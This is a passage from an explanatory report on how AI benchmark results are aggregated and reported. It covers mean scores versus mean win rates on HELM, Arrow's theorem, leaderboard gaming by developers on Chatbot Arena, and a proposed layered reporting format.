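which assumes that a point on one scenario is worth as much as a point on any other. A weighted score drops that assumption:

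weighted score = Σₛ wₛ × xₛ

The weights wₛ add up to 1 and reflect a judgment about how much each scenario matters. If they match the mix of requests that a product receives, and every xₛ is an accuracy, the result is the share of requests the model is expected to get right.

The mean win rate ignores the size of the scores and counts victories. If there are M models, and a model beats vₛ of the others on scenario s, then

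mean win rate = (1 / S) × Σₛ vₛ / (M − 1)

This rule assumes that every win counts the same, whether the margin is 30 points or 0.1.

Liang and colleagues used the mean win rate for HELM Lite, HELM's cheaper successor. Its scenarios have different metrics, such as exact match for exam questions and word overlap for translations, and they considered averaging these "dubious semantically". Wins can be averaged because a win means the same thing under any metric. But they acknowledged that a mean win rate can't be interpreted in isolation, because it depends on which other models are in the comparison. A model with a rate of 0.9 could have answered 95% of the questions correctly, or 15%. The rate is also useless for tracking progress, since an unchanged model's rate will fall as better models join the leaderboard.

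GPT-4 had the highest mean win rate in HELM Lite, but Yi 34B was best at answering questions about stories and Llama 2 70B at answering web users' questions from memory.

Stanford CRFM (2025) went back to the mean score for HELM Capabilities, a leaderboard with five scenarios, because the mean win rate depends on which models are compared and small changes in scores can reverse ranks. HELM Long Context, a later leaderboard for tasks with very long inputs, also reports means. The table uses its published scores to show how much the choice between the two measures matters. It lists the five of its 11 models with the highest means, along with mean win rates calculated from the same scores (a tie counts as half a win).

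| Model | Mean score | Mean win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.588 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.530 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.527 | 0.70 |
| Palmyra X5 | 0.525 | 0.67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.519 | 0.72 |

GPT-4.1 ranks first either way, but Maverick and GPT-4.1 mini swap second and fifth place. Maverick beat GPT-4.1 mini on three of the five tasks, two of them by less than 0.01, and lost the other two by 0.04 and 0.09. With 100 items per task, the two narrow wins could easily be chance, which supports Stanford CRFM's second reason.

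The mean also, less obviously, gives more influence to tasks with a wider range of scores. Summarisation scores on this leaderboard ran from 0.110 to 0.176, while scores on one of the question-answering tasks ran from 0.35 to 0.70. Going from the worst score to the best adds 0.013 to a model's mean for summarisation and 0.070 for question answering, so the question-answering task has about five times as much influence on the ranking. Llama 4 Scout had the best summarisation score but ranked eighth overall. Probably nobody chose to give summarisation so little weight, which results from the narrow range of scores that its metric produces.

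An evaluator could rescale the scores on every task to the same range, but the rescaling depends on which models took part, so the ranking would again depend on the set of models.

### Cycles and reversals in HELM's MMLU results

The difficulties grow when a ranking has to combine different properties, such as accuracy and speed. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, treat each metric as a voter. One model beats another if more metrics favour it. They applied this rule to HELM's results on the 57 subjects of MMLU. On formal logic, three models had these results:

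| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length of answer (bytes) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Each winner has a majority of the three metrics, but the wins form a cycle, so no ranking can agree with all three results.

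This cycle wouldn't trouble many buyers. GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 in the vote because it is 0.08 seconds faster and its output is 0.17 bytes shorter, even though GPT-4 is 25 points more accurate. Ignoring length, a buyer would prefer GPT-3.5 only if they valued a saved second at more than 300 points of accuracy. A majority vote, like the mean win rate, discards the size of these differences, which a buyer needs to choose between the models.

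Gordienko and colleagues found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. That figure overstates how common cycles are, because they counted a subject if any three models formed a cycle under any three of six metrics.

Their second finding, that adding a model can change the order of the others, is more worrying for leaderboards. They took the 15 most accurate models on each of 57 subjects, ranked them by their average rank on accuracy, time and length (which gives the same order as mean win rate), and then added one more model. In 44 subjects, this changed the order of the original 15.

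On world history, for example, adding Llama 2 to the comparison moved Claude 3 Opus from third to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5, although none of the three models' scores had changed. Llama 2 was less accurate than all 15 other models and came last overall. But it was faster than Opus and slower than GPT-3.5, so Opus lost a place on speed and GPT-3.5 didn't.

### Arrow's theorem and its exceptions

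The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that problems of this kind are unavoidable for any rule that works only from rankings. Applied to benchmarks, his theorem says that with at least three models and two metrics, no such rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of rankings by the metrics.
- It always produces a complete ranking without cycles.
- If every metric puts one model above another, so does the overall ranking.
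- The order of two models depends only on how the metrics order those two, and not on any third model.
- No single metric always decides the result.

Ranking models by majority vote across metrics can produce cycles, in which model A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Under the mean win rate, the order of two models can change when a third is added or removed. Ranking by accuracy alone avoids both problems, but it ignores every other metric.

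The theorem doesn't apply to the mean score, because the mean uses the size of the scores. Adding Llama 2 can't change the order of two other models' means. This is a strong argument for Stanford CRFM's change of rule, but a mean is only sensible if a point on one scale is worth a known amount on another. That assumption is a fair approximation for two accuracy scores, but it makes no sense for accuracy and seconds.

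Zhang and Hardt's *Inherent Trade-offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (2024) concludes from the theorem that the more a benchmark's tasks differ in how they rank models, the more easily irrelevant changes alter its overall ranking. If all the tasks ranked the models identically, any sensible rule would give that same ranking, and adding a model could never reverse the order of two existing ones. It is therefore hard for a broad suite to both add information and rank models stably, because the metrics most likely to add information are those that rank models differently from accuracy, and these also make the overall ranking fragile.

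The reply from Gordienko and colleagues is that real metrics don't produce every possible combination of rankings, so the first of Arrow's conditions asks for too much. They identify three patterns under which majority voting gives a coherent ranking and meets the remaining conditions. (The guarantee for two of them requires an odd number of metrics.)

Rankings are **single-peaked** if the models can be placed in a single line so that, on every metric, models rank lower the further they are from the top model in either direction. With three models, this means that one of them never comes last. On questions about human ageing, the newer of two GPT-4 versions was the most accurate, GPT-3.5 was the fastest and the older GPT-4 gave the shortest answers. The older GPT-4 came second on the other two metrics, so it beat each of the other models on two of the three metrics. On formal logic, each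 model came last once, so the rankings were not single-peaked.

Rankings are **group-separable** when every set of models can be split into two groups so that no metric ranks a model from one group between models from the other. A set would split this way if some of its models were both slower and less accurate than all the rest.

**Distance-restricted** rankings are nearly identical, with any two metrics disagreeing about at most one pair of models.

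The researchers checked how often these patterns hold, using 83 sets of models and 42 sets of metrics. At least one pattern held on all 57 subjects in 46.5% of the combinations. The choice of metrics made a large difference, as the results for sets of three metrics show:

| Metrics | Single-peaked | Group-separable | Majority ranking without cycles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three for accuracy | 99.98% | 99.77% | 100.00% |
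| Two for accuracy, one for efficiency | 82.39% | 88.33% | 99.94% |
| One for accuracy, two for efficiency | 39.79% | 53.61% | 80.84% |

The top row offers little reassurance because its accuracy metrics are all versions of exact match that differ in how much extra text they allow, so they nearly always agree. The bottom row is closest to a broad suite, and about one in five of its cases has no coherent majority ranking. Comparing more models is also harder. With three metrics, 92.6% of cases were single-peaked for three models but only 22.6% for nine, and many public leaderboards have more than nine.

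The reply therefore weakens the impossibility result but does not justify a single ranking for broad suites. Its practical advice is more convincing. If none of the patterns holds, Gordienko and colleagues suggest testing the majority ranking for cycles directly, then looking for one model that beats every other. If there is none, the evaluator publishes a shortlist, the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. A shortlist is often enough for a buyer. For accuracy, time and length on MMLU, 81% of cases had a full ranking and 84% had an overall winner. In a test of older machine-learning programs on 80 datasets, only 40 datasets gave a full ranking, but 61 had a winner and 18 of the other 19 gave a shortlist.

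### For and against a single number

Anyone choosing a model still has to rank the candidates when the evaluator doesn't. If a hospital is buying one model and the evaluator supplies only a grid of 98 cells, the hospital's staff will weight the cells in their heads. Those weights will be less consistent than published ones, and nobody will be able to criticise them.

A single overall score also helps a developer who tests a new version every night. With 40 item groups, some scores will rise and others fall each time, so the team needs a rule for deciding whether the version is an improvement. If the evaluator fixes that rule in advance, a company whose model got worse can't claim progress by citing only the groups that improved.

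The main objection to a single aggregate score is that it contains value judgements that readers can't see. In HELM Long Context, equal weights gave summarisation very little influence on the overall score. A developer who wanted a higher rank on that benchmark would do better to work on question answering, even if customers mostly wanted summaries.

Developers do respond to such incentives. Companies widely cite the rankings of Chatbot Arena, which come from public votes. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. They also trained a model on mixtures with increasing shares of Arena data. As the share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Some of that gain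 could be real improvement at answering the public's questions, but ArenaHard uses the same kind of prompts as the training data, so the result can't show that the model improved at anything else.

Singh and colleagues also found that the Arena let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions in a single month before the release of Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and each rating had a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average, by luck alone. Real versions differ, and picking the best one is a legitimate reason to test, but readers see one rating and don't know that it is the best of 27.

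Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the Arena, and they disclose this. Regardless of who makes them, their proposals are reasonable. They propose that no company should be able to withdraw a score and that each should have a public limit on private versions, such as three at a time.

A company can also be selective about how it runs a test. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) reports that Google compared Gemini Ultra's score of 90.04%, obtained with an elaborate prompting method, with a GPT-4 score obtained with an ordinary prompt. Gemini Ultra scored 83.7% with the ordinary prompt.

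Hidden weights are a problem specific to reporting a single number. Private versions and special prompts would distort a profile just as badly, and the remedy for both is to disclose them.

### What profiles and item results make possible

A profile lets each reader apply their own weights, but it can also make selective reporting easier. If two equally good models take a test with 20 item groups, each will come out ahead on about ten of them by chance, and either model's developer can publish a chart showing only the wins. Readers are protected only if the evaluator chose the groups beforehand and reports all of them.

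A full profile can also be too long to use. Most readers would look at only a few of the numbers, and they might not pick the right ones.

Item results go further because they let outsiders group items in ways the evaluator never considered. In *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (*Science*, 2023), Ryan Burnell and colleagues asked researchers to break down performance by features of the items and to release the result for every item. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* adds that these releases should share one format so that researchers can combine results from different evaluators.

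Researchers used the released answers of 183 models on five HELM leaderboards to estimate the difficulty of more than 78,000 questions. Stanford CRFM then added adaptive testing to HELM, so the software can pick each new question to suit the model's estimated ability.

Single answers can be just as useful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best score on the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro in HELM Capabilities. One question it got wrong gives the three altitudes of a triangle and asks for the area. Claude set up the right equations but then miscopied 2K/15 as 2K/30. Its answer suggests a slip in arithmetic, which a reader who saw only a low geometry score might have mistaken for weak geometry.

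Publishing requests also lets readers find the evaluator's mistakes. A bug in the first version of HELM Arabic omitted the passage from some questions that depended on one. Anyone who opened one of the faulty requests could have seen that the passage was missing. Stanford CRFM fixed the bug in 2026, which slightly changed some scores. Without published requests, a discrepancy between evaluators is almost impossible to resolve. For one 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, Stanford CRFM found four published MMLU-Pro scores that ranged from 51% to 72%.

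The most serious drawback of publishing items is leakage, because developers may train on them. The evaluator can limit this by publishing the text of some items and only the marks and group labels of the rest. Outsiders could still regroup the private items by label, estimate their difficulty and see which ones changed between versions, but they couldn't read the answers or look for errors in the answer key. An independent auditor with access to the text would have to check those items.

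Item results also make it easy to mislead readers with selected examples. With 1,000 answers to choose from, a critic can pick those that make a good model look bad, or a company those that make its poor model look good. Choosing the printed examples at random prevents this.

### A layered report

These forms work best together, with the shortest first and each followed by the evidence behind it. The table shows such a report for model B, using the hypothetical results from earlier sections and a few new ones. The ranges are 95% intervals.

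| Layer | Entry for model B |
| --- | --- |
| Decision | Scheduling assistant: about 54% expected, below the required 75%. Reading assistant: 88%, above the required 80%. |
| Profile | Arithmetic: 86% of 600 items (83–89%). Reading: 88% of 300 items (84–91%). Dates: 20% of 100 items (13–29%). Typos broke 6% of right answers, and an unaltered repeat broke 1%. |
| Weaknesses | Dates: 60 of the 80 failures involve leap years. Supplying the needed fact corrected 45 of these, and an irrelevant fact corrected 5. The cause of the other 20 failures is unknown. |
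| Items | Prompts, answers and marks for 700 items. Marks and group labels only for 300 private items. Twenty failures, chosen at random, with a reviewer's notes. |
| Conditions | Model version, date, prompt, tools and reasoning setting. The developer tested three versions, and the report links to all three results. |

The evaluator should print the weights behind the 54% (50% dates, 30% reading and 20% arithmetic) beside the result, because another buyer may have a different mix of requests. If 10% of requests involved dates, 60% reading and 30% arithmetic, the same profile would give about 81%, and model B would pass.

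For a property such as cost, the decision layer can show the accuracy-cost frontier, so that no one has to decide how many points of accuracy a dollar is worth. Severe failures, such as leaking a customer's data, need a separate limit.

The evaluator should set the groups, weights and required scores before seeing any results. The weaknesses layer is the exception, because it is meant to record what nobody expected. For each weakness, the evaluator should note whether it reappeared on new items.

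Reporting the next version in the same layers makes changes easy to follow. Suppose the developer fixes the leap-year problem, which raises model B's score on dates to 80%, but the new training lowers its arithmetic score to 74%. Its score over all 1,000 items falls from 80% to 79%, so it would look slightly worse on a leaderboard. But its score as a scheduling assistant rises from 54% to 81%, which now meets the standard.
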